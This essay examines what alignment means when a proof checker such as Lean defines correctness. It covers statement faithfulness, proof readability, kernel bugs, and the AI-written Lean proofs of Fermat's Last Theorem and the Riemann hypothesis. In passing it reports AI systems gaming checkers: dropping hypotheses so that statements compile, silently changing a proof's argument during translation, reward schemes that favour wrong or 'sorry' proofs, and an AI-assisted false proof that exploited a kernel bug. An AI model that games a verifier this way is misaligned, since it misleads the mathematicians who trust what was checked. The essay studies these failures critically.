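# What alignment means in domains where a checker already defines correctness

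## What a proof checker decides and what it leaves open

Alignment, in artificial intelligence, means getting a system to do what people want. For most tasks, no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, so developers train models on human judgments about which of two answers is better. Formal mathematics is an exception because a proof checker, a program that accepts or rejects proofs by fixed rules, decides whether a proof is correct. Test suites play a similar but weaker role in software. Alignment still matters where a checker exists, because mathematicians also want proofs they can follow, lemmas general enough to reuse, and files that still work after the next software update, and the checker tests for none of these.

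The matter became practical in 2026, when machines began to write formal proofs in bulk. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that people spent about 20 work-years on the roughly 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about the densest way to stack spheres. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. announced a formal proof of a related theorem, on sphere packing in 24 dimensions. Its AI had written about the same number of lines.

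### Lean, its kernel and its library

A formal proof spells out every step down to the axioms and the rules of logic. There are far too many steps for a person to check, so a computer checks them. Mathematicians most often use Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean are all written as code.

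People rarely write a proof term, the complete low-level record of an argument, by hand. They write tactics, which are commands that carry out one step ("split this goal into two cases") or start an automatic search. Lean runs the tactics to build the proof term. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the term against the statement and accepts or rejects it. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. The design suits machine-written proofs well because, if the kernel accepts the result, it doesn't matter whether a tactic has bugs or a language model guessed all the tactics.

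Nearly everyone builds on Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, which Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started in 2017. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in its 2.5 million lines, from more than 700 contributors. Someone whose proof needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from Mathlib instead of proving it again.

Mathematicians use the word "theorem" loosely for a claim together with its proof, but Lean separates the two. A statement is code that expresses a claim, and it can be well-formed but false. A proof is a second piece of code, and the kernel always checks the two together to decide whether the proof establishes the statement.

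### Two proofs of one easy statement

Take the fact that the intersection of two sets does not depend on their order. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Refactor*, use it as a small example, and a proof in explicit steps, close to theirs, looks like this (the text after each double dash is a comment, which Lean ignores):

```
theorem inter_swap (s t : Set ℕ) : s ∩ t = t ∩ s := by
  ext x                            -- compare the sets element by element
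  constructor                      -- two directions to prove
  · intro h                        -- suppose x lies in s ∩ t
    rw [Set.mem_inter_iff] at h ⊢  -- "in the intersection" means "in both"
    exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩               -- swap the two halves
  · intro h                        -- now suppose x lies in t ∩ s
    rw [Set.mem_inter_iff] at h ⊢
    exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line up to the `:=` is the statement and the rest is the proof. Mathlib also has a tactic, `tauto_set`, for identities of just this kind, and with it the proof shrinks to one call:

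```
theorem inter_swap' (s t : Set ℕ) : s ∩ t = t ∩ s := by
  tauto_set
```

The same contrast appears in pure logic. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* gives two proofs of "p and q implies q and p", one in explicit steps and one as a single call to `grind`, a tactic whose search methods come from automatic solvers.

Which proof is better depends on who is using it. A student who wants to know why the fact is true can learn that only from the long proof. A library maintainer would probably take the short one, since there is less code to maintain and the fact is too obvious for anyone to study its proof. A working mathematician writes neither, because Mathlib already contains the theorem. Someone who has to repair the file after an update may find the choice harder. The long proof refers to a library lemma, `Set.mem_inter_iff`, by name, so it fails if somebody renames that lemma,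 though at a line that shows what went wrong. The short proof doesn't refer to any lemma by name, so the renaming doesn't break it. If a new release changes how the tactic searches, however, the short proof can fail, and it has no written steps to repair.

Another fault a reviewer would notice in the long proof is that its two halves are the same argument with the sets exchanged. A careful author would put that argument in a lemma and use it for both halves.

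### Ranking proofs that the checker accepts

Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, a paper on training models to rewrite Lean proofs, put the situation in a form general enough for all the cases that follow. Let c be the context (the imported library, the local definitions), x the statement and y a candidate proof. The verifier is a computable function v(c, x, y) with the value 1 if y is a sound proof of x in c, and 0 otherwise. The accepted proofs of x then form a set,

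F(c, x) = { y : v(c, x, y) = 1 }.

Both proofs of the intersection fact belong to this set, so v does not distinguish between them. Choosing between them requires a second function, a real-valued metric μ(c, x, y). The task is then to find the y with the highest μ among those with v = 1.

Fu and colleagues begin with a preference relation, "this proof is better than that one", rather than a numeric score, and require the new proof to establish the same statement as the old. A rewrite may also add helper lemmas to the context, so they compare pairs, each consisting of a proof and its context. This matters particularly for generality, because whether a lemma is stated broadly enough to reuse depends on the statements in a file, and a score based only on the proof of one fixed statement will miss it.

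The notation also shows why a single run of the checker can't detect brittleness. A proof is brittle when v(c, x, y) = 1 but v(c′, x, y) = 0 for some c′ that differs only slightly from c, say by one software release, and each run tests only one context. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that two of the 26 Lean files behind a website's pages no longer compiled under the newest Lean. A machine can measure brittleness by running v in other contexts, but it can't measure readability this way, because readability depends on a reader and v does not take a reader as an argument.

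Correctness and style must now be combined into one training signal, and there are two obvious ways to do it. A correctness gate rejects every proof outside F and scores the rest on style. A weighted sum scores each proof as w·v + μ, where w is the weight on correctness. Suppose a model produces three candidate proofs of one theorem, and a judge rates their style from 0 to 10. Proof A is correct but rambling, B is correct and fairly clear, and C is short and elegant because it skips the hard step, which makes it wrong.

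| Candidate | v | Style μ | Gate | Sum, w = 2 | Sum, w = 5 | Sum, w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct, rambling | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| B, correct, clear | 1 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 16 |
| C, wrong, elegant | 0 | 9 | rejected | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With w = 2, the wrong proof, C, scores highest. With w = 5, the best proof scores highest, but C still scores above A. Many training methods learn from preference pairs, which are two outputs with one marked as better, and pairing A with C would teach the model to prefer the wrong proof. The sum is guaranteed to rank every correct proof above every wrong one only when w exceeds the largest possible gap in style, here 10 points.

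For some metrics, the gap between scores has no upper limit. Suppose μ is minus the number of lines. Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof. A "proof" consisting only of `sorry` is one line long, so it scores −1. A correct proof of L lines scores w − L, which is lower than −1 whenever L is greater than w + 1. No fixed weight w prevents this for every theorem, because some theorems need longer proofs. The gate avoids this problem as long as v returns 0 for `sorry`. The designer has to make sure that it does, because Lean compiles a file containing `sorry` and only prints a warning.

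### What the statement has to say

All of this takes x for granted. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem statement means. Lean's kernel answers the first.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example of a misstated theorem in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is harmless in one respect, since any attempt to prove the statement will fail to compile.

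A misstatement that happens to be true is worse than a false one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three versions of a theorem from first-year analysis, that every continuous function f on a compact set attains its maximum. The faithful Lean version says that for a nonempty compact set K there is a point x in K with f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. Without "nonempty", the claim is false, because the empty set contains no such x. With the quantifiers exchanged, so that for every y there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), the claim is trivially true, because x can equal y. The kernel will accept a proof of that last version, and a later author may cite it as the real theorem.

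Optimization against the checker can produce such errors. *Sage* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that translate problems from English into Lean statements, with compiler errors as the only feedback. These systems often remove a compiler error by dropping or trivializing the hypothesis that caused it, so the statement compiles but no longer means the same thing as the original problem.

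Models are not yet good at catching differences between a formal statement and its source, and people miss them too. For *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), Feng, Mao and colleagues had four experts mark, phrase by phrase, where 460 Lean statements agreed or disagreed with their textbook sources, then gave eight models the same task. The best model at finding defects, GPT-6 Astra, reached an F1 score of 47.8 percent (F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of reports that were right). It found every defect in only 34.3 percent of the defective items. One of their examples comes from a linear algebra textbook that treats real and complex vector spaces together. The formal statement in an expert-curated benchmark covered only complex spaces until other experts corrected it.

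Short statements are quick to check by eye, but others depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard points to a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal verification of the classification of finite simple groups. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have read the crucial ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable, since a wrongly defined group would most likely have made the theorem false, but a successful proof would not reveal an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

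Buzzard wrote his post after OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, around 45 percent of them with some Lean code. He proposed four questions to ask before believing that "the proof is checked in Lean": whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether the proof rests only on the standard axioms, and whether a second, independent kernel accepts the proof. On the first question, he counted around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is Corollary 5.4. The Xena Project post makes clear that OpenAI never said the code always covered the main theorem. OpenAI had published some Lean code alongside each of those papers, and in some cases the code covered intermediate results. A reader who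 sees "with Lean code" would be wrong to assume that the main theorem has been checked. The owners of the 26 files mentioned above asked themselves the same four questions, and Artificial Wasteland lists thirteen statements on the site's own pages that claimed more than the files prove.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its prose

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning the velocity becomes infinite in finite time. The company published a paper and a Lean proof. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI said the result settles options C and D in the official statement of the Millennium Prize problem.

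Two separate complaints followed, one of them about the statement. Option C allows an external force to act on the fluid, and most experts had been thinking of a fluid without one. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who considers the Clay problem settled but the main problem still open. The formal statement can match the official text perfectly and still fail to address the question people wanted answered, and comparing the Lean statement with the text would not reveal this.

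The other complaint, about the argument, bears more directly on what readers can expect from a verified proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared passages of OpenAI's paper with the Lean code and found that they diverge. They begin with a school-level example, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof of this, based on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a Lean proof that compiles, but it used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the compiled file does not confirm the original argument.

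The clearest mismatch between the Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code is in Lemma 8.6. For a function F on a two-dimensional torus, the lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the solution of a certain linear equation by derivatives of F. The prose proof expands F in a Fourier series with frequencies k. Solving the equation adds one power of |k| to the bound, so using m + 4 derivatives of F leaves terms of size (1 + |k|)⁻³. In two dimensions such a series converges when the exponent is greater than 2, so m + 4 derivatives are enough. The Lean code uses a series with exponent 4 and therefore needs m + 5 derivatives, which makes its result weaker than the one the paper states. The Lean proof of a later pressure estimate uses a different method from the paper's and gives a different bound.

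Bastounis and colleagues grant that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not say that the prose proof is wrong. The compiled proof also shows that the theorem does not need the stronger estimate, since it uses only the weaker one. But Lean has not checked Lemma 8.6 as printed, so an analyst who wants to use that lemma cannot rely on the formalization. OpenAI's repository offers formalizations of the "results" in the paper, and whether that includes every intermediate lemma depends on how one reads the word.

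This happens because, in the notation above, a system that translates a prose proof into Lean keeps revising its candidate y until v(c, x, y) = 1. The prose proof serves as a hint and is not part of the test. If it contains an error, the system has a strong incentive to work around it. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a task no program can always solve. That result concerns all possible texts, so it is little guide to how hard one particular paper is to translate. Even without it, wanting the formal proof to follow the paper's argument is a preference among accepted proofs, and someone has to specify it.

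### Bugs in the checker

Sometimes v itself is wrong. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. De Moura (2026) writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report. An older version of nanoda, an independently written checker, had also accepted the file, because of an unrelated bug. Paulson (2026) notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had such bugs, and says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura sees the episode as support for independent checkers, since the false proof needed two different bugs to pass both the kernel and nanoda.

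Defenses have since improved. Lean now comes with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*), and one of them has a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. Breitner, who created that kernel, had by December seen no AI agent try to exploit a kernel bug unless someone asked it to (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*).

A false proof can pass Lean's checker even when the kernel has no bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* derives the theorem from a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code, though the trick was immediately visible in the list of axioms that Lean prints on request. For proofs from untrusted sources, which Lean's developers say include unreviewed AI output, the Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the statement in a trusted file, and comparator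 confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, but it can't check whether the user wrote down the right one.

### How a correct proof ends up opaque or brittle

Even if the checker is sound and the statement matches what its author meant, a trained model can, for several reasons, still produce proofs that nobody wants to read or maintain.

Training may not reward clarity at all. If the only reward is v, every member of F(c, x) earns the same reward, and the model will return whichever kind is easiest to find. Fu and colleagues call this a compile-first objective and say it typically produces useful arguments buried inside one long proof, definitions invented for a single problem, and heavy automation with raised resource limits. Math Inc.'s sphere-packing proof gives a rough idea of how much unnecessary length a working proof can contain. Hales reports that "golfing"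 (shortening a proof that already works) later cut it from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

Designers may instead reward quality through a proxy metric that rewards the wrong thing. Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The two intersection proofs show how this could happen. Two of the metrics in ImProver 2 are the number of tactics and the number of library lemmas named in the proof, with fewer counting as better. The explicit proof has eight tactics and names one lemma. The automatic proof has one tactic and names none, so it wins on both metrics, though neither reflects the student's interest. It still depends on the library, since an automatic tactic may use many lemmas without naming them. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge this and call their metrics proxies that no reviewers have validated. Rewarding a higher number of separate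 lemmas also has a risk. Fu and colleagues warn that it can reward fake modularity, where a model splits a proof into pieces that mean nothing on their own.

The last possibility is that training for clarity makes a model prove fewer theorems. A gate ensures that no wrong proof earns a reward, but it does not ensure that the model finds as many right ones. For example, a model might prove 60 of 100 theorems when it can write in any style, and 54 after training for readable proofs. The gate still works every time, but the model loses six theorems because it no longer writes the ugly proofs that settled them. How much this matters depends on when the system makes its proofs readable. A model that must write clearly on its first attempt has no earlier proof to fall back on, whereas a system that starts from an accepted proof and looks for a better one can keep the original if the search fails,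 and loses only computing time.

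## The machine-written Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

In the second half of 2026, AI systems wrote Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, each several times longer than Mathlib. The Fermat proof formalizes an argument that mathematicians had known since 1995. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis established a new result, and its author released it without a prose version. Lean accepts both, so they are useful for studying what a correct proof can still lack.

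### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof ran to 129 pages and drew on decades of earlier work. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard started a community project to formalize it in Lean, which he expected to take years. In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's language model, completed a formal proof in 11 days.

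Claude worked as a team of agents, copies of the model running in parallel. In several earlier, failed attempts, the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform designed by Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University. It keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, which the agents used to decide what to prove next. Each statement has a description in ordinary language so that agents can find theorems that others have already proved. People occasionally set priorities but wrote no mathematics. About 7 percent of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, comes from the failed attempts.

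Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines. About 2.5 million of those lines are generated boilerplate, which is as much text as all of Mathlib. In the remaining 10.5 million lines, theorems and lemmas average fewer than 20 lines each, so the main obstacle for a reader would be how many there are.

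Anthropic describes the proof as "not yet in a form Mathlib would accept". The argument relies on deep theorems by Mazur, by Ribet, and by Langlands and Tunnell, and one likely obstacle is that Claude proved each of them only in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. That saves work, but a number theorist who wants Mazur's theorem for another purpose may find that the formal version doesn't cover their case. Another likely obstacle is duplication, because the 533,000 lemmas are local to the files that use them, and agents working on different files could easily have proved the same fact many times.

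Buzzard, whose own project the run overtook, was more positive. In a comment that Anthropic published with its announcement, he called such machine-written formalizations "robust enough to be built upon" and pointed out that the proof has many layers. The layers are good evidence for his view, because the agents could hardly have proved Ribet's theorem if the definitions beneath it had been unusable. But they are evidence only that other proofs can use the material, and Mathlib's maintainers also consider whether people can.

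The proof was hard to follow even as Claude was writing it. On the sixth day, the agents had just finished the part that depends on Mazur's work, and a human reviewer had remarked on the route it took. Dozens of agents had each proved their own pieces, so Claude had to read back through the finished theorem statements to work out which of Mazur's arguments the proof had followed. It concluded that the proof used one from a 1977 paper and not the better-known one from 1978.

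### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis states that the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all have real part 1/2. The zeta function is a function of complex numbers that encodes the distribution of the primes, and if the hypothesis is true, the count of primes up to a given size stays close to its expected value. The generalized hypothesis extends this to Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on.

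On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of both Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives its size as 175,187 files and about 17 million lines of Lean. Only one file contained any comments, according to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news report. Alpöge released only the code, without a paper. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts his explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Claude had produced one, and its first theorem began by observing that a real number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. Alpöge thought it would be wrong to publish such a text.

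Mathematicians had settled the question of correctness by the next day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, expresses "full confidence" in the proof and goes through Buzzard's four questions. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Community members copied that formal statement into a separate file that imports only Mathlib, and two tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two with formal proofs of their own reliability.

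Nobody involved had read the argument. The communities end their statement by looking forward to work that will explain the proof's new ideas, so they treat explanation as a separate job that still has to be done.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, noted that Alpöge had announced three results on the same day, two of them with coauthors. All three involved heavy use of AI and came with Lean proofs, so they are equal by the checker's standard. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists them from most to least "digested". The first is a blowup result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, with a paper that people can read. The second is blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations without an external force, the version that many experts had found missing from OpenAI's September result.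 Its paper is technically readable and its strategy is clear, but it still needs proper writing up. The Riemann proof is the least digested.

### How much of the length was necessary

A 17-million-line proof might be that long because the theorem is hard, or because nobody tried to shorten it. Good evidence on this question appeared within a week.

The first attempt to shorten the proof was a volunteer project called rh-trim, set up to map the proof and cut it down. Jay reports that the volunteers used automatic tools to delete everything the final theorem didn't depend on, and that this would have removed at most about 8 percent of the code. The trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers also found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, many of them established theories that Mathlib did not yet have. At that point it would have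 been reasonable to conclude that the theorem needed most of those 17 million lines.

On November 25, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a new version that he, some colleagues and Claude had made. It proves the same five theorems, with identical statements, and comes in two editions. Sernau compared about 15 million lines in the earlier version with about 76,000 in the new one, a roughly 200-fold reduction.

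| Version | Lines of code | All lines, with comments and blanks | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, November 20 | about 15 million | about 17.4 million | 175,187 |
| Readable edition, November 25 | about 300,000 | 477,000 | 801 |
| Compact edition, November 25 | about 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

Deleting unused code had failed because a line can be used without being necessary. Suppose one file takes 400 lines to prove a formula for every dimension n, and a second file uses the formula only for n = 2. The final theorem relies on the second file, so a tool that removes unused code has to keep all 400 lines. But someone who copies the proof into the second file and sets n = 2 may find that five lines are enough.

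Sernau disclosed little about his method, but he described roughly three steps. He expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications across the old file boundaries, and then grouped the result into definitions again. Some parts needed a different mathematical argument. For example, the new proof avoids everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a question in algebraic number theory that the original dealt with at length.

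The shorter proof passed the same kinds of checks as the original. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels, and all accepted it. Jay puts its build time at one to two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine with Mathlib already built, compared with 21 hours on a powerful cloud server for the original. Unlike the original, it came with an open-source license, so other people may modify and build on it.

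Most of the proof's length therefore had little to do with the theorem. When Alpöge released the proof, he had not had time to look for shorter arguments, and he expected people to find some quickly. Claude also wrote all the code in the short editions, so a model of the same family could produce a much shorter proof when asked. The first version is thus a poor guide to how short a proof the model can write, though this evidence doesn't show how Anthropic trained the model or whether its training rewarded long proofs.

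Even 76,000 lines may not be the minimum. Jay quotes a developer, jychang, who had been shortening the proof independently with a single agent, using OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol on a $100 subscription. He had finished about 70 percent of it in 35,000 lines when Anthropic's version came out. At that rate, the full proof would have been about 50,000 lines, though the remaining part may well have been the hardest.

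It is harder to say whether the Fermat proof would shrink as much. Part of its 13 million lines builds theory that Mathlib lacks and that any first formalization would have to build. But the Riemann proof also needed a great deal of theory that Mathlib lacked, and its compact edition fits that theory and the rest of the proof into 76,000 lines. The Fermat proof could probably be cut substantially too.

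### Short and readable are different goals

The same team made both editions at the same time, and its proof was longer when it wrote for readers. The readable edition has about four times as much code as the compact one, not counting comments.

*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) responds to complaints that OpenAI's proofs offer no insight. Stan Letovsky, who wrote a doctoral thesis in the 1980s on getting computers to understand programs, suggests that one measure of a proof's comprehensibility might be its size relative to a shared library. If the library already defines groups and modular forms, a proof can use those concepts without defining them. A proof can also shrink when its author notices a recurring pattern and names it. A model that doesn't introduce such definitions makes its proof both longer and harder to follow.

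Letovsky's thesis program rewrote programs to expose familiar patterns. He notes that this can require expanding definitions as well as introducing new ones, because a pattern may not be visible until the code around it is expanded. Sernau's procedure also expands and introduces definitions, and its success supports the idea that a search can find much shorter equivalents of machine-written proofs.

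It gives less support to size as a measure of readability. Over the first 50-fold reduction, from 15 million lines to 300,000, shorter probably does mean more readable, since nobody can read 15 million lines. Between the 300,000-line and 76,000-line editions, the shorter one seems not to be the more readable, at least in the opinion of Sernau's team, which wrote both. Letovsky allows for this, saying that there may be criteria besides size and that comprehensibility and insight may need to be separated. Nobody has yet tested the two editions on readers. Sernau's team said when it released them that no mathematician had read the proof in full, so "readable" describes what the team intended.

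### Whether a checked proof also has to be understood

Computer scientists argued about unread proofs long before models could write them. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the idea of proving computer programs correct in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, simplify it and use the result in their own work, which exposes mistakes. In their view, formal proofs about programs were too long and tedious for anyone to do this with them, so nobody would have good reason to believe them.

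The 1979 argument doesn't explain well how the Riemann proof came to be believed. Specialists trusted the proof within a day, when practically nobody had read it. Many people helped establish that trust, but they examined the statement, the build and the checkers rather than the proof's reasoning, and this was enough to settle whether the theorem is true. The other half of the 1979 argument holds up better, because retelling and simplifying a proof also turns it into something other mathematicians can use, which a kernel doesn't do.

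In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston argued that mathematicians' work is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one part of this. His example was the 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, which caused a long controversy. He thought that few people seriously doubted the theorem, and that people wanted to understand a proof as well as to know the theorem was true.

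The reactions in November 2026 were very similar. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but, according to Torres, predicted that mathematicians would not be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean and would need years to distill the ideas.

A year earlier, in *Discussion*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Buzzard, Rute and colleagues (2025) debated the mathematician Emily Riehl's proposal to hold AI-generated mathematical text to a higher standard than human work and require formal verification. Tao argued that people looking for a proof try different strategies, compare their attempts with earlier papers and learn from what fails. Some of this finds its way into the finished text, for example in the order of the argument or the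 choice of notation. He said a machine-generated proof can pass every test and still lack this "penumbra" of insight. The Riemann proof meets Riehl's requirement of formal verification about as well as any proof could, but it is also a near-perfect example of the lack of insight that worried Tao.

Eric Vergo replied in the same thread that the insight need not be lost. A model working with Lean leaves a written record of every attempt, error message and change of strategy, whereas people forget and wipe their blackboards. Tao partly agreed. When he used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical constructions, he found the intermediate attempts in some ways more interesting than the final results. Timothy Chow objected that a record of every misstep can make an argument harder to follow.

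The Fermat run supports both Vergo and Chow. Anthropic published extracts from Claude's reasoning, and some contain what a finished proof leaves out. On the third day, for instance, Claude abandoned a planned approach because it had wrongly assumed that certain coefficients had bounded denominators. But the run produced about six billion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of 40,000 novels. A complete record is useful only if somebody can find the instructive parts, and Claude itself chose most of the published extracts. Anthropic did not verify the mathematics in them.

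One argument for putting certainty first is that prose proofs are unreliable. Anthropic notes that a prize for Fermat's Last Theorem attracted 621 incorrect proofs in its first year, 1908. Wiles's first version had a serious gap, which a reviewer found after two months and which took a year to repair. According to the Xena Project post, three of the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Alessandro Masullo wrote a 940-page prose proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis without AI, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it on the same day that Alpöge released his. According to Torres, another mathematician had been reading Masullo's proof for months, but about eight hours after it was posted, Vakil reported that several people had found problems with the help of AI models.

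A certified theorem is also useful immediately. Many number theory papers prove results assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and those results now hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone understands the proof. But anyone who wants to adapt its method to a related problem, and any student who wants to learn from it, does need to understand it.

The two camps therefore disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic expects that formal proofs may be the only way to keep up with AI-generated mathematics, but it says in the same passage that they should not replace an exposition that people can understand. The camps still disagree about how much of the job is done once the checker accepts a proof. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao says mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for digestion, by which he means exposition, refereeing and the later work in which a result is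 "given its right proof rather than its first proof". This seems right when first proofs are easy to produce. It is also reasonable to think that readable accounts can come later, but only if somebody will write them.

### Explanations written after the proof

OpenAI's October release is the harder case for that assumption because it contained hundreds of papers at once. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, quotes a writer who found most of the papers, perhaps all, hard to read even for experts. The writer expects that people will produce enlightening versions, but that this will take time. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarizes. Tao took some comfort in there being a human author to ask about the Riemann proof. A reader who gets stuck in a paper produced from one prompt may have nobody to ask except another model.

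Another model may sometimes be able to fix a poorly written paper. The writer describes how someone named Lance asked Claude for a better-written version of the paper on the unique games conjecture, a central conjecture about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Lance got one, and the writer wondered why OpenAI hadn't done the same before publishing. This is one person's favorable impression of one rewrite, so it is weak evidence about whether the new version is faithful to the original or whether specialists learned more from it. But it suggests that at least some of the poor writing could have been avoided with little effort.

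For the Riemann proof, two guides appeared within days. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis (2026)* divides the argument into 14 components, with links to the Lean source. It shows how much of the proof an outsider can already follow. The argument concerns a sum over prime powers,

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y, with the sum over all n ≤ y.

Here Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and zero otherwise, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The terms after the sum cancel its predictable growth. Apart from the constant log 2π, the remainder comes almost entirely from the zeros of the zeta function. A zero ρ with real part β contributes a wave whose height grows like y to the power β. If every β equals 1/2, the waves together stay within about 0.046·√y. A single zero with β greater than 1/2 would produce a wave that eventually exceeds this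 bound.

The proof rules out such a wave by showing that certain positive combinations of sums like G stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε), for any small ε, at every x in a window from Y to Y^(3/2), where Y can be arbitrarily large. An upper bound on such windows is enough to exclude every zero to the right of 1/2. The zeros come in pairs, ρ and 1 − ρ, so a zero to the left of 1/2 would have a partner on the right. This excludes zeros on the left too, so all of them lie on the line.

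A patient reader can follow that much, but it is the more familiar part of the proof. The hard part is proving the bound on the windows, which requires chains of about √x theta lifts (a theta lift builds one highly symmetric function out of another) and advanced tools from algebraic number theory. The guide outlines this part and points to its code, but does not reduce it to an argument a person could check by reading.

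Rubinstein's own guide is more detailed and stops at about the same place. He wrote it with Claude and two other AI systems, Codex and Gemini. A 164-page first version was ready the day after Alpöge's release, and a 265-page second version followed a day later. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, but it reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Rubinstein calls the guide a work in progress and marks what he takes from the Lean proof.

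Marking this is important because any prose account of a Lean proof can disagree with the code, as Bastounis and colleagues found in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper. Alpöge's proof had no paper, so this problem could not arise until the new explanations were written. With Rubinstein's list of unproved hypotheses, readers at least know where they have to rely on the code.

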